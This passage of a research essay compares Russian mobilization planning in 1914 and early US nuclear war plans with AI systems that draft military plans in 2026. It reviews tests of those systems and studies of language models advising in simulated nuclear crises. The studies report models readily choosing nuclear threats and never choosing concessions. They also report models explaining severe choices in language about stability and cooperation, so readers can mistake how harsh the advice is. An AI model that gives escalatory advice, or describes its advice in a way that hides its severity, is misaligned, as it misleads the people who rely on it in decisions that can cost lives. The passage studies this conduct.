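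So having a second plan did not remove the difficulty of switching. The Austro-Hungarian staff had planned for a war against Serbia and a war against Russia, and had fixed a date for choosing between them, but it had apparently not prepared the switch well enough for its own railway officers to trust it. A Russian plan against Austria-Hungary alone could have had the same weakness, and the Tsar would have discovered it only when he tried to add the Warsaw and Vilna districts.

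### The first American nuclear war plan

The United States had a similar experience with its bombers and missiles in the 1960s. Until 1960 the Air Force and the Navy made separate plans for nuclear war. These plans assigned several weapons to the same targets and could have sent aircraft into the explosions of other American bombs. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, led a joint staff at Omaha that merged them into the first Single Integrated Operational Plan. It took effect in April 1961 as SIOP-62.

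The plan called for American forces, given enough warning, to use more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. It contained more than a dozen options, but they differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare. A president could choose a larger or smaller attack, but every option would have hit a mix of nuclear bases, other military targets and cities.

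In September 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on the American nuclear war plan. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the text in 1987. Lemnitzer said that the attack was designed to be carried out as a whole, and that leaving out parts of it would bring serious risks. The United States could hold back strikes on some countries, but it could not quickly rework the plan for circumstances the planners had not expected. Yanushkevich had told the Tsar much the same about Russia's railways in July 1914.

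The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked what would happen if China was not in the war. Power replied that they could leave China out, but he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would spoil the plan. Shoup objected that it was not a good plan if it killed so many Chinese people when it might not be their war. None of the other senior officers present supported him.

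During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House and Pentagon officials worked on an alternative to the existing war plan. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's staff, outlined a surprise attack by a few dozen bombers on Soviet nuclear bases, which he thought would kill far fewer civilians. The outline had targets and numbers, but no crews had trained for it. It remained a draft, and Kennedy's advisers argued over whether anyone should have written it.

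Officials then spent about fifteen years adding options.

| Plan | In force from | Choice it offered | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIOP-62 | 1961 | How much of the force to launch, depending on preparation time | Nearly the same range of targets every time |
| SIOP-63 | 1962 | Five main attacks, from nuclear forces alone up to cities, with some countries separable | Even the smallest was enormous |
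| SIOP-5 | 1976 | Smaller attacks on selected targets | Doubts about keeping such a war limited |

In the original design of the Minuteman missile, crews would have had to launch a squadron of 50 together. Engineers had to change the launch system before crews could fire a few missiles and keep the rest. Before then, a president who asked for a small missile attack would have been told, truthfully, that it was technically impossible.

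The later options were not very usable either. Kaplan also recounts that in the 1970s Henry Kissinger asked the military for a limited nuclear response to an imaginary Soviet invasion of Iran. The officers proposed using nearly 200 weapons along the Soviet border, and Kissinger asked whether they were out of their minds. They returned with a plan to block the roads into Iran with an atomic mine and two other weapons. Nobody had decided what such a small attack was meant to achieve, and Kissinger rejected this plan too because he thought the Soviet leaders would take it as a sign of weakness.

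Critics also doubted that leaders could control a limited nuclear war once it began. Communications might fail after the first explosions, and Soviet radar operators could not know how many more missiles were coming. A limited option is less useful if the other side cannot tell that it is limited. German intelligence had a milder version of this problem in July 1914, when it reported that Warsaw was mobilizing even though Warsaw was not on the Tsar's list.

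### The case for a single plan

The officers who kept a single plan had a better case than their critics usually admit. Schlieffen, the younger Moltke's predecessor, made the strategic argument in 1901 remarks that Gross quotes. He argued that Germany lay between France and Russia and could move troops from one front to the other by rail, but would be outnumbered on both if it split its army. It therefore had to defeat one enemy quickly while only holding the other, and strike the first blow "with full force". A country weaker than its combined enemies may have only one plan with any chance of success, and every corps it holds back for another case reduces that chance.

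A single plan is also faster and more reliable. Units can rehearse it, and railway officers can correct its faults year after year. Conrad's army deployed more slowly against Russia because its plans were flexible, and that flexibility failed when he needed it. SIOP-62 had a similar justification, since it replaced competing plans that could have destroyed American aircraft.

The remaining argument is that governments are more likely to use an option when it is easy. Kokovtsov would have found it harder to talk the Tsar out of a partial mobilization in November 1912 if the army could have said it was well rehearsed and safe. If the Tsar had gone ahead, Austria-Hungary might have responded with a similar measure. Critics of limited nuclear options worried that a president might order a small attack if one were available, but would keep negotiating if the only option were a catastrophic one.

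These arguments are sound only if the war the planners choose is by far the most likely one, or if smaller wars are almost certain to turn into it. Moltke could say this about France with some confidence. The Russian staff could say it about Germany with rather less, and Power could not say it about China, which by 1961 was quarrelling openly with the Soviet Union.

Speed is a good reason for a single plan only if moving first brings an advantage. In Van Evera's analysis, that advantage depends on how secretly a side can move, how much moving first changes the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would allow it to take or hold. If any of these is close to zero, haste gains little. In July 1914 governments noticed each other's mobilizations within about a day, so the gain from secrecy was small, although generals on every side believed it was large. Missile submarines later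 made haste less valuable in American planning too, because a president who could count on weapons surviving an attack had less reason to launch everything at once.

The argument about temptation holds only if a leader without a small option will do nothing, as Nicholas more or less did in 1912. If he feels that he has to act, he will use the large option, as Nicholas did in 1914. Planners cannot know in advance which he will do, and the same ruler may well respond differently from one crisis to the next.

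Political leaders also have to understand the plan and fit their diplomacy to it. Germany's civilian leaders had approved the western deployment in peacetime, but Wilhelm still asked for an eastern one on 1 August. A government that knows it can fight only one kind of war should avoid commitments that could lead it into another kind. Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary on 5 July was such a commitment, unless its leaders were willing to fight France over Serbia.

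The last condition is that leaders can stop the plan partway without ruining it. An earlier German plan, which sent most of the army east, shows that this was possible. The troops facing France would mobilize but stay in their garrisons, with trains ready, until the staff knew where the French were attacking. Moltke's western plan had no such pause. It called for a surprise attack on Liège on the night between the fourth and fifth days of mobilization, which left German leaders less than a week between calling up the army and invading Belgium.

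## AI systems that draft and update military plans

In 1914 a general staff needed months to prepare a new railway timetable, and Russian officers saw little reason to do that work for a war they did not expect. An AI planning system, which drafts, tests, compares or updates military plans, can now produce a first draft in seconds, so a shortage of staff time would be a much weaker excuse for having only one plan today.

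Software that drafts and updates military plans spread quickly in 2026. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but people choose the targets. In August NATO announced that its Maven Smart System was fully operational (Military Strategy Magazine, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, 2026). The closest modern counterpart to the railway officers of 1914 is probably U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. During the Iran war, technical experts sat with its operators and built prototypes of dozens of apps (Vincent, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026).

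### From inputs to a ranked list

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a small, early experimental system in *COA-GPT*. (COA stands for course of action, the military term for one candidate plan.) They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model, to plan how a force would cross a river by four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. They described the terrain in words, listed the type and position of each of the 16 friendly and 17 enemy units, and supplied short extracts from military doctrine. They also required the model to give every friendly unit one of two commands, either to attack toward a place or to engage a particular enemy unit.

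The model returned a named plan with a short explanation and an order for each unit. A person could ask for changes in ordinary language and get a revised version. Once someone had approved the plan, the researchers ran it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, which counted losses and kept a score. A side gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost ten for each of its own units destroyed and each retreat back over a bridge. A unit that crossed the river, destroyed one enemy and was destroyed itself therefore earned its side a net ten points. A general with few reserves would have chosen different weights, and the software would have favoured different plans.

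Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. After human feedback, the best version scored on average 3.4 per cent less than a human expert, who controlled the units throughout the game with a mouse and keyboard. It also lost more units than the expert, perhaps because each unit followed its opening order to the end. The result slightly overstates the software's ability, because the enemy mostly stayed in fixed positions and the human feedback included tactical ideas, such as splitting the force to attack both enemy artillery units.

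The Army has kept developing COA-GPT, and in July 2026 it took the system to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The system was designed to let leaders show what they wanted by drawing on a shared map. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) promises planning in seconds instead of hours or days but contains no test results.

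Newer research systems check plans more extensively before a person sees them. In *IFPV* (2026), one set of AI agents breaks a commander's intent into actions and checks them against hard constraints. A simulation then plays the plan against an opponent and scores it. This raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with asking a language model for a plan in one step. The comparison was with simpler software, so it doesn't show how the system would compare with a trained staff. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) also describes AI wargames as support for planning, alongside language models that generate the options.

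In the end, the commander sees a short list of options with a few measurements beside each. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations of Maven in which a user picks a target and compares the available forces by time to strike, distance and fuel. The fastest option may use the most fuel, so somebody has to decide which measurement matters most.

### The Air Force's experiments

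The US Air Force has published some of the most detailed figures, from a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the software, and the Air Force compared its output with that of military crews working without it. The table combines an interview with Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, with two official accounts by Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

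| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Plan a sequence of actions, such as moving aircraft to another base |
| Software | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Options in under a minute |
| Crews without it | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Options in about 19 minutes |
| Usable options | Software about as accurate as the crews; 70 per cent valid in one case | 97 per cent for the best tool, 48 per cent for the crews |

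In DASH-2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review one company's solutions to a single problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and some of the faults were easy to miss. Claude gave the example of the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. He thought more preparation time would fix such errors, and Henley reports that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised its validity from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

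The DASH-3 result is more impressive, but the comparison put the humans at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organizers had deliberately taken the crews out of their usual work (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The crews had an hour to solve problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. Ohlund pointed out that "the computer does not forget", whereas people forgot or confused some of this material under pressure.

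Before the tool that scored 97 per cent started work, its developers had put all the data into a consistent form, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. The published comparison is between this tool, the best of several, and the ordinary performance of the crews. The average tool would presumably have done less well. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many it scored. Organizers had to add the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

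Later experiments have added limited evidence. Ohlund reported faster decisions and more viable options after MASH, a follow-up in May 2026, but analysts were still working on the data when *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) described it. In the latest DASH experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers measured the operators' workload. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) does not give the number of options or the share that were usable.

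### Planning for a whole theatre

Mobilizing an army is a much larger problem than choosing a weapon or rerouting some aircraft, and the American Thunderforge programme is closer to that scale. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system is for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and its intended uses include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theatre (Defense One, 2025). According to Scale AI, Microsoft supplies language models and Anduril, a defence company, supplies the modelling and simulation.

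Indo-Pacific Command planned to try the tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An official told Defense One that the command was using online AI tools this way for the first time (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*).

The main published test result is that planning teams with the software finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, and their work was as good or better. Mission analysis is the early stage in which a staff works out what its orders require and what resources it has to carry them out. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, attributes the test to a "leading defense research organization" without naming it. It also reports that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, which used to take specialist programmers weeks. Scale AI's own advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action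 (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, stretches the 36 per cent figure to cover strategic and operational planning in general. If mission analysis takes a quarter of a staff's planning time, cutting that by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by only 9 per cent.

Canadian and British personnel took part in DASH-3, and NATO uses its Maven system across its operational headquarters. Planning software in China or Russia is harder to judge from outside because armed forces seldom publish this kind of test.

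Good results in a test may also not carry over to real use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on assumptions which AI agents weaken. Testers assume, for example, that the system they examined is the one people will later use. But an agent that picks its own sources and keeps a memory may behave differently a week later, even though nobody has declared a change. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as the claim that a system works within a defined set of missions.

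Railway timetables are much easier to check than to write. Simple software can detect two trains scheduled for the same stretch of track at the same time, whether an officer or an AI agent put them there. It is less able to detect errors in the list of trains used to build the timetable. Given Kaniv county's outdated horse counts, a planning system would have produced a consistent schedule for horses that were no longer there.

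### July 1914 as a planning problem

The example below assumes that the Russian General Staff had such a system in July 1914. It reuses the invented corps from the Moscow district and the 1,000 reservists. The journey times are also invented, and the arithmetic uses whole days.

| Input | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Corps | One, in the Moscow district, ready to load on the morning of day 10 |
| Trains | 130, leaving at 32 a day, so about four days to send them all |
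| Journeys | Four days to Lublin or to Proskurov; two days from Proskurov to Lublin |
| Reservists | 1,000 at one assembly point: 600 for local regiments, 400 for a regiment near Warsaw |

Lublin is again the destination for a war with both enemies, and Proskurov the one for a war with Austria-Hungary alone.

If the staff asks for the fastest readiness against both enemies, the system's plan will be to call up all 1,000 reservists on day 1 and send the corps straight to Lublin, where it arrives on day 18 (10 + 4 + 4). This is a small-scale version of Schedule 19. The objective gives no credit for being able to start with a partial mobilization, so examining one would not improve the plan's score, and a faster computer would only produce the same schedule sooner.

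Now suppose that the government adds some requirements:

- It may mobilize the four districts on day 1 and order general mobilization at any time up to the morning of day 13.
- If it does, the corps must reach Lublin no more than three days late, by day 21.
- If the general order never comes, the corps must be at Proskurov by day 20, in case Austria-Hungary attacks.
- The corps must stay together, and a train that has left must finish its journey.
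- No reservist may join a regiment other than his own.

The last requirement is fairly easy to meet if officials' lists show each man's destination. Officials can then summon the 600 local men on day 1 and the other 400 when the general order comes. The dates are harder. In the table, the general order comes as late as the government allows.

| Candidate | At Proskurov if there is no general order (limit: day 20) | At Lublin if the general order comes on day 13 (limit: day 21) |
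| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains leave for Proskurov on day 10 | Day 18 | Day 24 |
| Trains leave for Proskurov on day 12 | Day 20 | Day 26 |
| The corps waits in barracks until day 13 | Day 21 | Day 21 |

Each candidate breaks one of the limits, and so does every other departure date. Suppose the first train leaves on day x. If x is less than 13, the trains are already running when the general order arrives. The corps then has to finish its journey to Proskurov (day x + 8), load again (four days) and travel to Lublin (two days), arriving on day x + 14. Since x is at least 10, that is day 24 or later. If x is 13 or more, the corps reaches Proskurov on day x + 8, which is day 21 or later. The officers would therefore have been right to tell the ministers that no compatible plan existed.

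A useful system would go on to search for the smallest changes that make a plan possible. Here there are at least four.

| Change | Who would have to accept it | At Proskurov | At Lublin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide about general mobilization by the morning of day 12 | The Tsar and the foreign minister | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Let the corps reach Proskurov a day late | The commander facing Galicia | Day 21 | Day 21 |
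| Let the corps split for a few days | The General Staff | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Choose the destination at a junction on the way | The railway officers | Day 18 | Day 18 |

If the corps may split, its trains can start for Proskurov on day 12. When the general order comes a day later, 32 trains have left. The other 98 go to Lublin and arrive on day 20. The first 32 reach Proskurov by day 17, load again in a day and, if a double line is free, also reach Lublin on day 20.

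The junction gives the best result. Suppose the routes to Lublin and Proskurov divide at a place outside the Warsaw district, three days' travel from Moscow. Trains that leave on day 10 begin to arrive there on the morning of day 13, just as the government must decide, and railway officers can send all of them either way. The corps reaches either destination on day 18, as early as under the single schedule. The two plans would have ranked equally under the first objective, and a staff that saw only the ranking would have had no reason to prefer the flexible one.

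This example makes the planners' problem easier than it was, because it has only one corps. With thirteen, several would reach the junction together, and the lines beyond it might not have enough capacity for the plan to work. Someone would need the 1914 railway maps to check whether the Russian network had a suitable junction, and as far as the surviving accounts show, nobody looked for one.

The system's plan depends mostly on the objective and limits it is given, and in July 1914 several people would have supplied them. Danilov and Dobrorolskii would probably have entered the first objective, because they expected to fight both powers. Sazonov would have asked for a mobilization against Austria-Hungary that kept out of the Warsaw district. He would probably not have added the requirement about a later general order, since he did not know that switching from partial to general mobilization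 was a problem. The system would then have produced a plan that sent the trains to Proskurov on day 10, which works well only as long as Germany stays out of the war. The three-day limit depended on what Russia had promised France. Only the Tsar could have set all the requirements together, and he would have needed advice on which ones to set.

Current systems also depend on whoever writes the question. Two researchers chose the point values in COA-GPT, and the Air Force wrote the "commander's intent" for DASH-3. An objective for a mobilization would also have to leave out much that mattered in 1914. A timetable can include days and trains, but it can include Germany's reaction to a mobilized Kiev district only as somebody's guess. A fast timetable also does not show whether a model's advice about such a crisis would lean toward escalation.

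### What becomes cheaper

AI systems would most clearly save time in drafting. Given good data, ordinary optimization software could solve the example above. A language model would mainly help officers state the problem and understand the answer. A modern staff could have written and compared many versions of a timetable in the six days between Sazonov's first inquiry and the Tsar's final order.

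Software also makes plans easier to check. It can test a plan against a late general order, a broken bridge or a shortage of wagons, and report which limit the plan breaks. This would help most with switches between plans, which staffs tended to neglect. A computer could reasonably be expected to draft twelve sets of timetables, one for each way that Conrad's wars could grow, which was too much work for his officers.

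Software may save the most work in updating plans, because a second plan usually goes out of date while the staff maintains the first. If a regiment moves to a new garrison, software can revise every timetable that includes it, but the stationmasters and regiments also need the new version. A plan that changes every night is worse than an old one if half the stations still have last month's orders, so the staff has to freeze each version long enough to distribute it.

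Generating options is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan, according to the framework behind the DASH experiments, and the only one that DASH-3 tested. If all 13 took equally long, doing that one instantly would save about 8 per cent of the time. The developers hope to build tools for the other steps, but Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Certifying new software as secure enough for classified networks can alone take months.

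### What still costs money, time and consent

To make the junction plan a ready option, the army would have needed food, fodder and ammunition for a whole corps at both Lublin and Proskurov, although the corps would use only one of these stores. The army would still have had to pay for the second store even if software had drafted the second plan faster.

Building track takes even longer. Proskurov would have needed platforms to unload 32 trains a day, and the junction would have needed sidings for trains that arrived before the government had decided. The strategic lines that France was helping to finance had a four-year deadline. Cutting the planning time from six months to an afternoon would have brought the last new line into use only a little sooner, if at all. A good AI system could have shown which missing siding was holding up the plan, and building it would have been a better use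 of French money than some of the alternatives.

The officers at the junction would also have to understand the instructions for both versions and trust the telegram specifying which to use. Richards and Arrington expect AI to allow smaller headquarters with more expertise per officer, but they warn that cutting too many people leaves a staff less able to cope with a broken network or the loss of a section chief in a crisis. A government that used AI to draft more plans with a smaller staff might have fewer officers able to carry out any of them.

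Allies also have to agree to a change of plan. Allowing a three-day delay would have meant changing what Russia had promised Joffre. The General Staff could have calculated the delay in minutes, but persuading the French to accept it would have taken a conference, and they might well have refused.

Rehearsal is perhaps the hardest part of the work of keeping a second plan ready to avoid. A simulation can show that two trains will collide, but it cannot give a reservist practice in finding his regiment, or a railway officer the confidence to redirect a corps at night. Conrad's railway officers lacked that confidence even though they had two plans and a fixed date for choosing between them. Russian reservists had few exercises, so practising a second plan would have left them less time to practise the first.

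## What AI advisers recommend and how people use the advice

In one Air Force experiment, planning software produced about 300 solutions to a single problem. The commander may still have little real choice, because the solutions could all be small variations on one idea, or the commander could approve the first without reading the rest. Much of the evidence on both risks comes from tests of large language models, which planning systems increasingly use to propose and explain options.

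### Whether the options really differ

Language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions, even when different companies built them, an effect researchers call an artificial hivemind. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that the effect generally appeared across languages, so a staff could not expect to avoid it by switching languages.

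The name comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and added eleven topics. They found one dominant answer and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers about time, while candles and glaciers each appeared in fewer than 3 per cent.

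Schaeffer and colleagues also criticized the baseline used by Jiang and colleagues, who had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. By that standard, almost any two answers to one question look alike. A stricter baseline uses pairs of answers that address the same question with different ideas. The original pairs still counted as very similar two to three times as often as these pairs, so some convergence remained. Neither team collected answers from people, so the results do not show whether answers from 15 models vary less than answers from 15 staff officers.

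The rare metaphors came largely from answers that offered several. Of the 37 metaphors in the 750 answers, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave only one. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1 per cent. If planning works the same way, a staff that asks an AI for the best plan will usually get the standard one, and will have to ask for several plans to see anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt, which any user can do without retraining the model, reliably made answers more diverse.

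However, short metaphors are very different from war plans. Two plans can also look different but rely on the same assumption, as variants A and G of Schedule 19 did.

Asking a model repeatedly helps only if it sometimes proposes the useful option. If that option appears in 10 per cent of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 per cent for five answers and 88 per cent for twenty. With twenty answers, someone still has to notice it among about eighteen more ordinary plans.

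The same problem can affect several staffs at once. Suppose three staffs each consult a system that misses a certain option 60 per cent of the time. All three miss it about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³) if the systems err independently, but 60 per cent of the time if they always err together. Errors could coincide because developers train their models on much of the same public text and then adjust them in similar ways.

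If different AI systems make the same errors, two governments facing each other in a crisis might both receive overly firm advice at once, and each might take the other's firmness as proof that its own system was right. Something similar happened in 1914, because most general staffs believed that attacking gave them an advantage.

Models do not agree on everything, though. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and choices that students had received in four crisis simulations. Agreement among the models was only moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Including the students lowered the score only to 0.39, so the models were barely more like one another than like the students.

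### What models choose in simulated crises

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate. In those crises, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

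Every model almost always avoided nuclear use, but nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Google's Gemini advised against any escalation most often, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

The advice often changed when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent some of a model's answers were for a nuclear option and others for a non-nuclear one. Two ministers who asked the same model the same question could therefore bring their ruler opposite advice, each believing that the model's answer supported his position.

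The models also differed in their crisis advice, with measurable differences between 27 of the 28 possible pairs on the escalation questions. But when asked whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, nearly all of every model's answers were no. A government therefore cannot rely on a single test of whether two systems give similar advice, because they may disagree on one question and give the same fixed answer to another.

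The details of a prompt also affect what models recommend. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM. Averaged across the models, that share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of a fictional crisis, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

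In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. But their explanations emphasized stability and cooperation, so a reader who judged the advice by its tone might have missed how severe the actions were.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 multi-turn games. Each turn, they chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

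This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that more options will bring more restraint, because the models already had concessions available. Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard for models to choose, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The games' design may also have contributed. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, whereas governments in a real crisis can sometimes find terms that both prefer to war. The instructions also gave one leader a reputation for taking risks.

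Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. On a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, its median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models and won six of eight with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time. Still, a minister who tells a model that only hours remain, as Sazonov would have on 30 July 1914, may push it toward a more forceful recommendation.

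Simple instructions can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small open model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. When they added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped choosing nuclear actions. Some escalation still occurred, and the score did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

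Elbaum and Panter also cut escalation by 48 per cent by lowering the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. But less randomness makes the answers more alike, so a planning staff that lowers the setting to get less escalatory advice may see fewer of the unusual options.

Earlier experiments, from 2024, had gloomier results. Rivera and colleagues, whose design Elbaum and Panter adapted, found that all five models they tested were prone to sudden escalation. According to Payne's summary, Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*, a Taiwan crisis game from the same year, the human players escalated while the AI played defensively. The newer models in the 2026 tests are not uniformly aggressive either, but they readily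 make nuclear threats, and their advice depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Developers have since replaced several of them with later versions, which may behave differently.

### Options that were not on the list

Most of these tests had models choose from a fixed list of options, so they couldn't show what a model might have proposed itself. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked for an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects.

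When the models rejected the listed options, they rarely proposed something entirely new. They usually combined two options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure or a fallback held in reserve. All 14 answers that rejected the list on arms control proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Of the 40 alternatives, 28 were close to what the same model had usually chosen from the list. Of the other 12, eight moved toward restraint or cooperation and four toward more force.

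The advice Nicholas received included no conditional options of this kind, such as calling up the four districts but holding back the trains. The results are some evidence that a model would have proposed such a combination if asked for options beyond the two orders before the Tsar. They are weaker evidence on whether it would have been a good option, because the researchers classified the proposals without testing them.

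### Whether people accept the advice

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who were not military officers discussed a decision in a live chat with either an AI or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the human's changed what they did when money or another reward was at stake.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, particularly if many civilians might be harmed. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, which is what military critics mostly worry about. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's researchers, reports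 in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, but warns against drawing too much from a single study.

The result seems to conflict with some reports from Gaza. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the study's remark that operators reportedly approved some of the AI's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Other researchers think those early reports were probably wrong. Soldiers may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching, or become less careful after approving hundreds of targets.

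*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may explain some of the difference.

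Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of the algorithm. That figure probably overstates the distrust. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Many of those trials must therefore be rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

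The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. The researchers see the cadets' response as well-judged trust, and it is sensible in ordinary life to prefer a tested adviser, but a reassuring label can also make bad advice more persuasive, even to trained people.

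Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about using AI in strategic decisions. They trusted the AI more when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, and officers may act differently when a system gives them an answer during a crisis.

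None of these experiments gave officers a ranked list of war plans, so claims about how much the ranking itself influences them still rest largely on argument. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, argues in *The Triage Trap* that the greater danger is that a system filters out options before anyone sees them. A commander who distrusts the top recommendation can choose the second one, but not a plan the system never showed.

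Talbert proposes requiring systems to show competing options and to hide their confidence scores until the user has recorded a judgment. Questioning a recommendation should also take no more clicks than approving it. These rules would slow decisions, and Talbert accepts that they make little sense for missile defence, where people have seconds to react. The Tsar's decision in July 1914 took days, so spending a few minutes looking at omitted plans would have delayed it very little.

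Nicholas was willing to overrule his generals but could not check their claim. The Israeli results suggest that if an AI adviser had rated waiting as safe and every general had disagreed, he might well have believed the generals, unless the AI could show him the details.

### Whether a second system would have helped the Tsar

Four advisers agreed on 30 July that Russia had to mobilize fully. The technical part of their case came from the same few officers in the General Staff, so their agreement was weaker evidence than four independent judgments would have been.

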